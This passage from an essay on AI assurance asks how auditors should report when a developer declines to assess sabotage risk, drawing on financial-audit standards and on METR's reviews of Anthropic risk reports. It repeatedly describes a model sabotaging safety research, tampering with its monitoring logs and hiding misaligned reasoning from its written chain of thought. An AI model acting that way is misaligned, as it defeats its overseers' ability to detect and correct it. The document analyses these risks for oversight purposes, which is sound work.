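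One report can contain both conclusions. ISA 705 allows different opinions on separate matters, such as a disclaimer on a company's results for the year and a clean opinion on its financial position at year-end. Whether a developer did its duty is likewise separate from how dangerous its model is. But after an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole, ISA 705 forbids a clean opinion on one part of them under the same accounting rules, because the two would contradict each other. By the same logic, an auditor that disclaimed a conclusion on catastrophic risk as a whole should not reassure readers about one threat in the same report.

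### The sabotage example under each subject matter

Suppose the developer's framework also requires assessments of biological and cyber risks, and the developer has completed both. Management asks the auditor to report on compliance with the whole framework. The missing sabotage assessment is a proven failure to comply, so the auditor has to choose between a qualified and an adverse conclusion.

An auditor might issue a qualified conclusion, stating that the developer complied with its framework except for the missing assessment, because the failure concerns one risk out of three. This would be reasonable if sabotage were a minor item in the framework and the company used the model only for drafting emails.

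In the example, however, the model helps with the company's research and monitoring. If it were sabotaging that work, it could also have distorted the tests behind the biological and cyber assessments. This possibility raises doubt about those assessments but does not prove them faulty, so on its own it would count as missing evidence. But whether the company can trust the model that helps produce its safety evidence is arguably fundamental to understanding everything else in the report, which supports an adverse conclusion. Below that conclusion, the auditor would state what the framework required, what management said when asked for the assessment, and that the auditor has not determined what an assessment would have shown.

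If management had asked only for a report on the duty to assess sabotage, the missing assessment would affect the whole subject of the report, and only an adverse conclusion would make sense.

If the audit instead concerns the level of risk, an auditor with good access should, under the logic of ISA 705, look for other evidence before treating management's refusal as a limit on the audit. It could compare the model's code changes with its instructions, repeat some experiments without the model's help and test whether the monitors catch planted acts of sabotage. If the results were strong enough, the auditor could reach a conclusion on the risk. By then, though, it would have done much of the work of a direct engagement, in which the auditor makes the missing assessment itself.

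The auditor may also lack enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The model helps maintain the monitoring software, so the logs may not reliably record what the model did. Some safeguards may exist only as plans that management has not explained. The auditor would then write something like: "We do not express a conclusion on the risk that the model sabotages the developer's work. Management made no assessment, and we could not establish that the monitoring records are complete."

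ISA 705 also allows an auditor to disclaim an opinion when they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot judge their combined effect. This is meant to be extremely rare in financial audits, but it could be common in judgements about sabotage, where the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the quality of monitoring all affect one another. Auditors would have to take care not to use disclaimers routinely to avoid difficult judgements.

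### Going concern

The closest precedent in financial auditing concerns whether a company can stay in business. Companies normally prepare accounts on the going concern basis, which assumes they will continue to operate for the foreseeable future, and management has to assess whether that assumption holds. Like an AI risk assessment, this requires judging an uncertain future event with severe consequences, and management has plans and information that outsiders lack.

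IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised), Going Concern* took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2016. Under the standard, if management has not yet assessed whether the company can continue as a going concern, the auditor discusses with management the basis for treating it as one. If the auditor finds events that cast significant doubt on the company's survival, such as large losses or loans it may be unable to renew, the auditor must ask management to make the assessment. If management is unwilling, the auditor considers the implications for the audit report. The guidance suggests a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, because the auditor may be unable to get enough evidence about, for example, management's plans for dealing with these problems.

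The guidance on refusal does not mention an adverse opinion. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when it concludes that the going concern basis is inappropriate, and management's refusal to make an assessment doesn't establish that. The auditor's opinion is about whether the accounts rest on a sound basis, not whether management made its assessment, so the auditor treats a refusal as missing evidence.

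ISA 570 also does not require the auditor to fill the gap: "It is not the auditor's responsibility to rectify the lack of analysis by management." The auditor may still be able to reach a conclusion if management's analysis is thin. The standard's example is a company with a history of profits and ready access to finance, whose management may make its assessment without detailed analysis. An AI auditor could perhaps reason the same way about a small model with no access to important systems. The developer in the sabotage example differs because its model does sensitive work and its management has made no assessment at all.

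This rule is good support for reporting a refusal, but weaker support than the sentence suggests. The auditor has no duty to write management's analysis, but it must still reach its own conclusion on whether a material uncertainty exists about the company's survival, even if the accounting rules do not explicitly require management to make an assessment. When warning signs appear, the auditor must do further work to settle the point. It then judges whether serious doubt exists, without estimating how likely the company is to fail. Applying this to sabotage, the auditor would say whether the evidence left serious doubt about the model, and would leave the full estimate of likelihood and harm to the developer.

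The IAASB has since revised the standard, effective for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), the auditor must now ask for the assessment whenever management has not made one, even without warning signs. If management refuses, the guidance treats the missing assessment as a possible limitation on the auditor's evidence, even where the accounting rules do not explicitly require one. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. The guidance no longer mentions a qualified opinion, but the auditor would still give one under ISA 705 if the effects were material but not pervasive.

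The revision keeps the rule that auditors need not rectify a lack of analysis, but adds that management's failure to make an assessment suited to the company's circumstances may indicate a deficiency in internal controls. If the auditor has found events that cast doubt on the company's survival, it must also tell the board about management's refusal. Before modifying its opinion over going concern, the auditor must check whether it has a duty or a right to report to an outside authority. For AI auditors, the point about controls may be the most useful of these changes, since it lets them treat the omission as evidence about how the developer manages risk, as well as a gap in their own knowledge.

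The auditor's own work has grown too. Under the revised text, the auditor designs procedures to find events that threaten the company, before considering management's plans to deal with them, and checks whether management has missed any. The auditor also evaluates the method, assumptions and data behind management's assessment. Some accountants objected to this change when the IAASB published its draft in April 2023. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the auditors of US public companies, reviewed 49 of the 78 comment letters. Seven commenters feared that the risk assessment requirements could blur the roles of management and auditor, or imply that the auditor had to identify every possible threat (CAQ, 2024). They included the AICPA, the accounting network Nexia Australia and the CAQ itself.

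The complaint applies easily to AI. If an auditor searches for every way a model might cause harm, management can wait for the results and then respond. But the seven commenters who complained were accounting firms and professional bodies, whose members could face more work and more blame under the new requirements. They still supported the greater emphasis on risk assessment. The regulators and standard-setters in the sample generally supported the requirements, and CAQ did not report that any of them complained about blurred roles. No investors sent letters, so the sample hardly represents the readers of audit reports. The complaint was also about the draft, and the final text has auditors do a substantial search of their own while still leaving the missing analysis to management. This suggests that auditors can search for risks without taking over management's assessment.

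### Internal control audits in the United States

US law offers a stricter precedent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. It also requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment. The PCAOB wrote Auditing Standard No. 2 to govern the auditor's work. *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator, contains the standard's text.

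The auditor could complete the audit only if management accepted responsibility for the controls, evaluated them against suitable criteria, supported the evaluation with evidence and presented a written assessment. If the auditor concluded that management had not met all four requirements, the auditor had to tell management and the board's audit committee in writing that it could not satisfactorily complete the audit. It then had to disclaim an opinion. The developer in the sabotage example might accept responsibility for its model, but it would not meet the other three requirements.

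This rule was strict, because an auditor could test the controls thoroughly and still have to disclaim an opinion if management had not done its own evaluation. During consultation, many companies had argued that the auditor should mainly review management's process and testing, to avoid duplicated work. The PCAOB rejected this and required the auditor to test the controls directly as well. Its *Background and Basis for Conclusions* explains that a review of management's work alone would not give enough assurance that management's conclusion was correct. Nearly all the investors and auditors who commented had supported direct testing.

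Under Auditing Standard No. 2, management also could not base any part of its assessment on the auditor's procedures, and the auditor was supposed to obtain a written statement that it had not done so. If management refused to provide such statements, the auditor had to withdraw from the engagement or disclaim an opinion. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not base its own assessment on the auditor's sabotage tests.

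The auditor issued a disclaimer even though the law required management to make the assessment. A breach of duty can be treated as a proven failure when the auditor is reporting on compliance with that duty, but here the auditor had to give an opinion on management's assessment and on the controls. Without an assessment, the auditor had nothing to evaluate for the first opinion. The same would be true of an AI audit whose only subject was the quality of the developer's risk assessment. The auditor could report that no assessment existed, but could not conclude that it was inadequate.

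Auditing Standard No. 2 nevertheless required an adverse opinion if the auditor found a material weakness, which is a flaw in the controls that leaves more than a remote chance of a material error in the accounts. An ineffective risk assessment function was a strong indicator of such a weakness at a company that needed one, such as a very large or complex company. A missing assessment could thus prevent the auditor from completing its work and also indicate a fault in the company. A frontier developer that relies on a powerful model and never examines whether the model might sabotage its work would seem to have a comparable fault. An auditor reporting on the developer's risk management could treat that as an adverse finding without estimating the risk of sabotage.

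The sample reports in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* gave readers one opinion on management's assessment and another on the controls. An opinion on the assessment alone could mislead readers. If management said its controls were ineffective and the auditor agreed, the auditor would report that the assessment was "fairly stated", which a hurried reader might take as good news. The PCAOB had noticed this problem while drafting the standard, and several auditors recommended always reporting directly on the controls. The same confusion would arise if an AI developer honestly rated its sabotage risk as high and its auditor said only that the rating was fair.

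The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the earlier standard for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007. It dropped the separate opinion on management's assessment, so the auditor now gives a single opinion, on whether the controls are effective. At the same time, the PCAOB amended a related standard that had repeated the rule requiring a disclaimer if management had not met its responsibilities.

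The change supports the view that readers care more about the underlying subject, here the controls, than about how well management evaluated them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still required management to make and publish its own assessment, so the change did not let auditors replace management. Under the current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors even take the date for their conclusion from management's assessment. US auditors can report directly on the controls, but management must assess them first.

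## The independence argument against making the assessment

The argument against making the assessment borrows from rules that accountants and internal auditors wrote to keep their work separate from management's. Applied to the developer that will not assess sabotage risk, it has four steps:

1. Assessing the risk is a responsibility of management.
2. An auditor that takes on this responsibility becomes part of what it audits.
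3. People judge their own work too kindly.
4. The auditor therefore loses the standing to give a conclusion on which others can rely.

Each step is true in some circumstances, but the argument works only where all of them hold at once.

### Whose job it is to assess risk

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the international code of ethics for accountants, gives the fullest definition of management's job. IESBA (2025) describes management responsibilities as controlling, leading and directing an entity, including decisions about its people, money, technology and other resources. The examples include setting policy, hiring staff, authorising transactions, deciding which of an auditor's recommendations to implement and taking responsibility for internal controls. Evaluating a risk is not among the examples, but they are only illustrative, and accountants must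 judge doubtful cases by their circumstances.

An auditor may not take on a management responsibility related to the subject of its engagement. This rule applies to direct engagements as well as attestation, so if evaluating a subject were always management's job, every direct engagement would violate it. The first step of the argument is therefore too broad as it stands.

A narrower version of the argument, that the auditor should not make management's decisions, is easier to defend. Management decides how much risk to accept, whether to keep using the model and which safeguards to add. Estimating how likely sabotage is and how much damage it could do informs those decisions without making them. In the sabotage example, the auditor can write that the developer's monitoring would probably miss a gradual attempt. But if it writes that the developer can continue using the model for safety research,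 it comes close to authorising that use. It also comes close to setting policy if it has to decide what counts as "low" risk under a vague framework.

The code's computing examples also fit AI developers well. An accountant who operates or monitors a client's systems related to the subject of the engagement, or holds the only copy of the relevant records, has assumed a management responsibility. The accountant may, however, collect and keep data during the engagement. The auditor may therefore copy the model's logs and study them for signs of sabotage, but it should not take over the monitoring meant to catch sabotage, even if it would do so better than the developer.

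Internal auditors have more experience of organisations that do not assess their risks. They work for the organisation they examine, so their rules do not transfer directly to an outside body, but they face the same choice between making the assessment themselves and reporting that it is missing. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), accepts that they will sometimes make it. The IIA's *Assessing the Risk Management Process* ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, the managers and control functions that would normally assess risk may rely on internal audit's assessments, and internal auditors may be the only staff who know how to make one. At the highest, managers own the process, and internal auditors can check the accuracy and completeness of management's assessment against their own.

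The UK's Chartered IIA takes a similar view. Its *Risk management and internal audit* says that in many small organisations the internal auditor may be the only person with any idea of how to organise risk management, and that it makes sense for the auditor to take this on, with some safeguards. Internal auditors also continue to assess risk after management has learned to do it. The IIA's *Standard 2120*, a guide to the profession's rule on risk management, says that internal auditors typically carry out their own risk assessments and use them to find significant risks that management has missed. These assessments are a tool for auditing management and do not replace management's own.

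This guidance is for organisations that lack the skill to assess a risk or have not yet done so. It does not address a frontier developer that has the staff to assess sabotage and declines, and none of these guides recommends that internal auditors assess a risk because managers refuse to. If managers have accepted a risk that may be too high for the organisation, the head of internal audit raises it with senior management and, if necessary, with the board. That procedure is closer to reporting the refusal than to doing the missing assessment.

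Some auditors examine how an organization manages risk without assessing the risks themselves. The government department Health Canada (2022) published an audit of its own risk management that covered policies, roles, tools and reporting. The audit did not cover whether the department had identified the right risks, how high they were or whether management had responded suitably. The auditors concluded that the department's practices generally supported identifying risks and using them in decisions, but that its branches had room for improvement. Readers can learn from the audit that the process broadly works, but not how high the risks are.

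When a safety framework or law requires a developer to assess its own risks, an auditor should not write that assessment for the developer, but it can publish a separate one under its own name. The objection that the auditor is doing management's job is strong against writing the developer's assessment, but much weaker against a separate assessment that states that the developer refused to make its own.

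### When the auditor becomes part of the developer's controls

Under the accountants' code, an auditor that assumes a management responsibility faces several threats to its independence. It may have to review its own work, acquire an interest in the result and become too familiar with the client. It may also end up promoting management's position because its views and interests have become too similar to management's.

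Whether any of this happens in the sabotage example depends on what the auditor examines and how the developer uses the result. A report on the level of sabotage risk describes the model and its safeguards but is not part of either. If the auditor is examining the developer's risk management, however, the report can become part of it. Suppose the board reads that sabotage is unlikely and therefore lets the model work on more sensitive systems. The auditor's judgement is then one of the company's controls, and any later audit of those controls has to cover it.

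When an accountant does work for a client that bears on the subject of an engagement, IESBA keeps their roles separate by requiring the accountant to be satisfied that management makes all the judgements that properly belong to it. Management must put a suitably skilled person in charge of its decisions, oversee the work, evaluate whether the results are adequate for its purposes and accept responsibility for any action that follows. The person in charge must understand the work but need not be able to do it.

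The developer's refusal makes these conditions difficult to meet. Managers who decline to consider sabotage may also decline to appoint anyone to oversee an assessment of it, and they could not evaluate the auditor's results without forming some view of the risk. If nobody in the company is responsible for deciding what to do, the auditor's recommendations can become decisions by default. An auditor that plans to make the assessment should therefore ask who will act on it. If nobody will, the auditor can still publish its own judgement for outside readers, but it should not supply the assessment as a service to management.

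### Evidence on self-review

IESBA defines the self-review threat as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work on which they now rely. This includes work by anyone in the same firm. The code treats this as a risk to manage and does not claim that everyone succumbs to it. Only research can show how large the effect is, and that research is more limited than the rules suggest.

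The experiment closest to the auditor's position is in Plumlee (1985), *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*, which examined whether internal auditors who had helped design a system of controls could later review it fairly. Plumlee looked at what they remembered about the system and how they judged it, and found evidence that helping to design it biased their review. The result is relevant here because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task. But it was a single study of accounting controls, and it gives little idea of how large the effect would be for AI risk.

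A later study isolates the effect of authorship more cleanly. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve short reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

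The argument and the judge were the same both times, so the change came from the belief that somebody else had written the argument. The participants also became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so they were not simply harsher towards other people. An auditor reviewing its own assessment of sabotage might likewise miss a flaw that it would catch in management's. However, the participants were solving brief puzzles, with no professional training in scepticism and no reputation at stake. The experiments also tested only people's views of their own arguments, whereas the code extends the threat to colleagues' work.

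Evidence from actual audits is less clear. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared US companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not, using auditors' fees from 1995 to 2000. If self-review had seriously damaged audits, companies whose auditors had also designed their financial information systems or done their internal auditing should have needed more corrections. They found no statistically significant link for either service, though they did find one for some unspecified services. Self-review may still have damaged audits, because companies chose which services to buy and a correction appears in the data only if somebody finds the error.

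Another study often cited in this debate, Brody and Lowe's *The New Role of the Internal Auditor* (2000), concerns a different bias. Brody and Lowe gave internal auditors a case about a corporate acquisition and varied whether their own company was the buyer or the seller. The auditors' judgements tended to favour their company's side. They had no earlier work of their own to defend, so the study is evidence of partisanship, which accountants call an advocacy threat. Ahlawat and Lowe (2004), in *An Examination of Internal Auditor Objectivity*, found the same tendency among auditors from outside firms who did internal audit work for clients, though weaker than among in-house staff. Both results suggest that any auditor working closely with a developer may come to favour the developer's side, whichever kind of report the auditor writes.

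The experiments make it likely that people review their own reasoning less critically than other people's. They do not show how much of this effect remains when a professional firm has second reviewers, written procedures and the prospect of legal liability. AI evaluators have fewer of these protections than large accounting firms, so they would be unwise to assume the effect is small.

### A first assessment has no earlier work behind it

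Even if people always judged their own work too kindly, the auditor in the sabotage example would have no earlier work to judge, because it has never assessed this model's risk of sabotage. The self-review threat requires an earlier judgement, and an auditor that makes the assessment as a direct engagement is forming its first. IESBA's specific guidance for assurance outside financial audits fits this reading. It identifies this threat in attestation engagements where a firm helped to prepare information and later gives assurance on it.

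An auditor that assesses the risks itself may still be overconfident about its conclusion, but so may an auditor that reviews management's assessment and decides it is sound. Any judgement carries this risk, so it is no special reason for the auditor to avoid making the assessment.

In a direct engagement, readers lose a second check on the assessment, because only the auditor is in a position to catch errors. In attestation, the people who know the model best would have a chance to catch them first. The reasoning experiments suggest that this loss matters, because people seem to find faults most reliably in arguments they believe to be someone else's.

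This loss makes the assessment less reliable without making the auditor less independent. A conflicted auditor has to remove the conflict or step aside, whereas an unchecked assessment needs a competent outsider, such as another evaluator, to check it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would hold auditors to standards, but it might not re-examine every assessment in time to influence how a developer uses its model.

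The comparison with attestation is also somewhat unfair to the auditor. Because management has refused to assess the risks, the auditor's assessment would be the only one. The auditor could provide a second review only if management changed its mind. An opponent can answer that the auditor should therefore press management to do so, but that argument is about incentives and does not depend on the auditor's independence.

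The last step of the argument, that the auditor loses its standing, is also too quick. Under the code, a threat to independence does not automatically disqualify an accountant. The accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider, weighing all the relevant facts, would probably conclude that the threat is acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, apply safeguards or give up the work. The test covers appearances as well as the auditor's actual state of mind. An outsider would see no earlier judgement for the auditor to protect in the first-year assessment, but might wonder whether the auditor had quietly helped management out of a difficulty. Stating plainly in the report that management refused to make its own assessment would remove much of that doubt.

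### The second year

The self-review threat returns if the developer adopts the auditor's work. Suppose the auditor's first report concludes that serious sabotage is unlikely. The developer needs an assessment to satisfy its framework, so it copies the auditor's reasoning into its own risk report, updates a few details and signs it. A year later, it hires the same auditor to check that report.

The auditor now has to evaluate its own reasoning under the developer's name. The IESBA code gives close parallels, such as an accountant who values an asset and then gives assurance on information that includes the valuation. If the auditor overlooked a way for the model to tamper with its own monitoring, the auditor must find that mistake and then admit that readers relied on it for a year. The auditor has a reputation to protect and tends to find its own arguments convincing. Two more of the biases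 listed in the code apply. Anchoring would keep the new estimate close to the old one, and confirmation bias would make ambiguous log entries look harmless.

It also matters whether the developer takes responsibility for the adopted assessment. If it does, the auditor faces a self-review threat that safeguards might reduce. If the developer merely republishes the text and the auditor remains responsible for it, attestation seems impossible, because the auditor must be independent of whoever takes responsibility for the information, which in this case is the auditor itself. The auditor would have to make a new direct assessment instead.

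Recurring audits create some self-review under every approach, and the amount depends on what the auditor did the year before.

| Auditor's work in year one | Subject of year two | Earlier judgement the auditor might protect |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that no assessment existed | The developer's first assessment | Hardly any |
| Checked the developer's assessment and accepted it | The developer's updated assessment | Its earlier approval |
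| Made the assessment | A fresh assessment by the auditor | Its estimate and methods |
| Made the assessment | A developer's report based on it | Its own reasoning |

The refusal report has a clear advantage in the table, because an auditor that has only recorded an omission has almost nothing to defend when it examines the developer's first assessment. Ordinary attestation reduces the second-year problem but does not remove it, because an auditor that approved management's assessment last year would also have to make an awkward admission if that assessment turned out to be wrong.

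Accountants' rules on the problem vary in strictness. For audits of financial statements, the IESBA code bars firms from providing certain services to clients that are public interest entities, a category that includes publicly traded companies. A firm may not provide a service if the results might affect the accounts or the related controls and its audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's own judgements. Under the code, no safeguard is enough to permit the service.

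The code has no equivalent ban for other assurance work, which would include reports on AI risk. It notes that people expect more independence when a public interest entity's results go to the public or a regulator. It also encourages a firm reporting to a regulator to disclose any self-review threat and the steps taken to address it. It suggests safeguards such as having people outside the assurance team do the earlier work and bringing in a reviewer who took no part in that work. If these would not be enough, the firm must change the scope of the service, give it up or end the assurance engagement.

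An AI auditor following the looser rule could therefore make the assessment one year and, with safeguards, check the developer's version the next. The stricter rule seems the better model for catastrophic risk. The ban exists because outsiders rely heavily on the auditor's independence, and they rely on it at least as much when a report concerns a possible catastrophe as when it concerns profits. California law already has its own ban on auditing one's own work.

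Under the standards behind the IIA's guide, since replaced by a newer edition, an internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous year. An annual audit of an AI developer would fall at the edge of this period. Waiting a year also does little if the old assessment is still in use, because the auditor would still be reviewing their own reasoning.

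The guide has two further remedies. One team of auditors can help with risk management while another assesses it, or the auditors can set up the process and hand it over to trained staff elsewhere in the organisation. Separate teams address the bias that the experiments measured, since nobody reviews their own argument. They do less about the firm's reluctance to contradict its own published report, and a small AI evaluator may not have enough specialists for two teams. A handover would be the better solution, but it requires a developer willing to take on the work.

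Rapid change in AI makes part of the problem easier. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases and say that assurance about individual models goes out of date fastest. By the second year the developer would probably be using a different model, and the auditor could reject a copied assessment as obsolete without calling its own earlier work wrong. It could make this easier by stating in the first report which model and safeguards the report covers and when it expires. But the threat models and test methods would probably carry over to the new model, so a mistake in them could remain for years. Using a different auditor in the second year would be the surest way to find it.

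### Payment by the client

Self-review is a separate problem from auditors pleasing whoever pays them, though people often confuse the two. IESBA treats a fee negotiated with and paid by the client as a self-interest threat in any assurance engagement. The fee may also allow the client to intimidate the auditor. IESBA's code bans fees that depend on the outcome, and it lists having a regulator or other independent party set the fee as a factor in how large the threat is. These rules apply regardless of who wrote the assessment.

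An auditor paid by the developer to make the missing assessment could please its client by rating sabotage risk lower than the evidence supports. An auditor that reports the refusal could also please the client, by giving a qualified conclusion where an adverse one was due or by accepting a page of reassurance as an assessment. But it would have less room to do so than an auditor rating the risk, which makes dozens of judgements that it could bias without anyone noticing. The fact that developers pay their auditors is therefore a modest argument for reporting the refusal, unrelated to the problem of auditors reviewing their own work.

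Credit rating agencies faced this pressure before the financial crisis of 2008, when banks paid them to rate packages of loans. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Scholl recounts how a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl expects AI auditors that compete for clients to put speed and low cost ahead of safety. The article is an opinion piece and simplifies the history, but the comparison is still useful because the agencies were making their own assessments, and their failure did not require them to review their own work.

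The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial they ran with the state's environmental regulator at 473 industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor that measured its emissions. For about half the plants, picked at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

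Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment shows that client selection and payment can corrupt the work of auditors who take measurements themselves and have no earlier work to defend, and that a regulator can greatly reduce this problem. It does not test self-review, so it cannot settle whether an auditor should make an assessment that management has refused to make. It also does not isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers changed the selection of auditors and the checks on them at the same time. The checks would be especially hard to copy, because a second technician can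 take another reading from a chimney, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will sabotage its developer's work.

Random assignment and central payment would be easier to transfer to AI. Brundage and colleagues want developers to disclose their financial relationships with auditors, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. METR refuses payment, but it still depends on the companies for access. Scholl notes that random assignment was one of the solutions discussed for credit ratings, but argues that it would remove the competition that some reformers expect to improve AI testing. Losing that competition seems acceptable when a developer has refused to assess a serious risk, because an auditor competing for that developer's business would have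 a reason to keep quiet about the refusal.

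## The objectivity argument for making the assessment

The main argument for having the auditor make the missing assessment is that the auditor would be more objective. Developers have reasons to find their own risks low. A reviewer who starts from a developer's document is more likely to move towards its conclusion than an outsider who starts from the evidence. Readers also need an estimate of the risk, not just the news that management refused to give one. If all of this holds, the auditor in the sabotage example should make the assessment, because it has the evidence without management's stake in the answer.

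Most research on how management influences auditors comes from accounting, though METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports add some evidence from AI. Nearly all of this evidence concerns reviewers who had management's own assessment to work from, but the auditor in the sabotage example does not have one.

### Why a developer might find its risk low

A developer that rates a risk as high may have to restrict the model, pay for more safeguards or explain to its board why it went ahead. In the sabotage example, it might have to stop using the model for coding and monitoring. Managers can reach a comfortable conclusion without lying, by asking fewer questions once the answer looks good. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries.

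The US rules on internal controls let researchers compare what companies and their auditors found. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing the controls. Managers had a legal duty to evaluate the same controls, so a company's own search can evidently miss much that an outsider finds. The study is weaker evidence about motive, because companies may have lacked skill or time, or left the testing to the auditors. The figure also excludes deficiencies that companies found and repaired early, and counting these would raise the companies' share.

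A developer also decides which risks its assessment covers. thezvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of the main threat models in its August 2026 report, and complained that the company conceded several objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have asked for an external review of that report but had not. These are one blogger's criticisms, and Anthropic argued that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own to include. But a reviewer who used the report as a starting point would have begun with the same omission.

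### How management's view influences the auditor

The most direct evidence comes from *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008), an experiment in which auditors assessed problems in a company's internal controls. Knowing management's own rating of each problem influenced the auditors' first judgements, and the experiment's design showed that this influence was unintentional. The researchers attribute it to the "curse of knowledge", the inability to ignore information already processed. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem just by resolving to disregard management's rating.

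Earley and colleagues also reduced management's influence by having auditors evaluate and write down how likely each problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect would be. Likelihood and size are also the core of a risk assessment, so in effect the reviewer does a small part of the assessment. This supports the idea that auditors judge better when they work from the evidence. It also suggests that a reviewer can recover some objectivity without replacing management's assessment.

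Experience may also help auditors resist management's influence. In another experiment, favourable information from management led less experienced audit seniors to rate controls more highly, but did not sway more experienced ones. AI evaluation is a young field, so few evaluators have spent years learning when to doubt a developer.

An auditor can also go wrong by adopting management's method. The experiment in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* concerned a company whose process for estimating a figure left out relevant information. Auditors who tested the estimate by reviewing that process would get falsely favourable results, because they would leave out the same information. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, cites experimental evidence that a significant minority of auditors adjust their tests improperly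 after finding a weakness in controls. A reviewer of sabotage risk could easily rely on a faulty process too. If a developer estimates the risk by counting alerts from its monitoring software, a reviewer who recounts the alerts will confirm the figure, no matter how many incidents the software missed.

### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic says it published its pilot report on sabotage as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. METR's review took about ten weeks and drew on the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, including that the company had not withheld any surprising feature of the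 model that would affect its dangerous capabilities.

METR could check these answers only in part. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Claude Opus 4.

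METR's questioning did uncover a mistake. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This pressure matters because developers read the reasoning for signs of sabotage, and training can teach a model to leave those signs out without changing what it does. Over the whole review, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, although some of the final objections were new.

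METR's main remaining disagreement concerned the same subject. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it didn't write down and the tests didn't reveal. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion. METR still thought such reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

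It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's document made METR more likely to reach that conclusion, because METR did not separately assess the same models from the evidence alone for comparison. Anthropic had listed nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR graded each one, agreed that all nine contributed little risk, and accepted that this was enough to show low risk overall. But it criticised Anthropic for concentrating on whether a model could spoil individual experiments and paying too little attention to whether it could steer safety researchers in a poor direction.

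### METR's review of the automated research report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR obtained the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, an internal review and some results of monitoring for faster AI progress.

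METR found several faults in the survey. Its most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who put the chance at 1% and staff who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, so the survey could not support a claim that the risk was very low. Participants also read in the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a specific danger level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

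Anthropic contacted the five participants who initially gave a higher answer to clarify their responses, but it did not contact those who had given the reassuring answer. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. Most of Anthropic's choices here made a low result more likely, though nothing suggests that it intended this. The case is probably the best evidence from AI that a developer's assessment can lean towards low risk.

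METR also objected to the reasoning. Anthropic assumed, without argument, that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. It also considered only full automation, although a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still greatly speed up AI progress.

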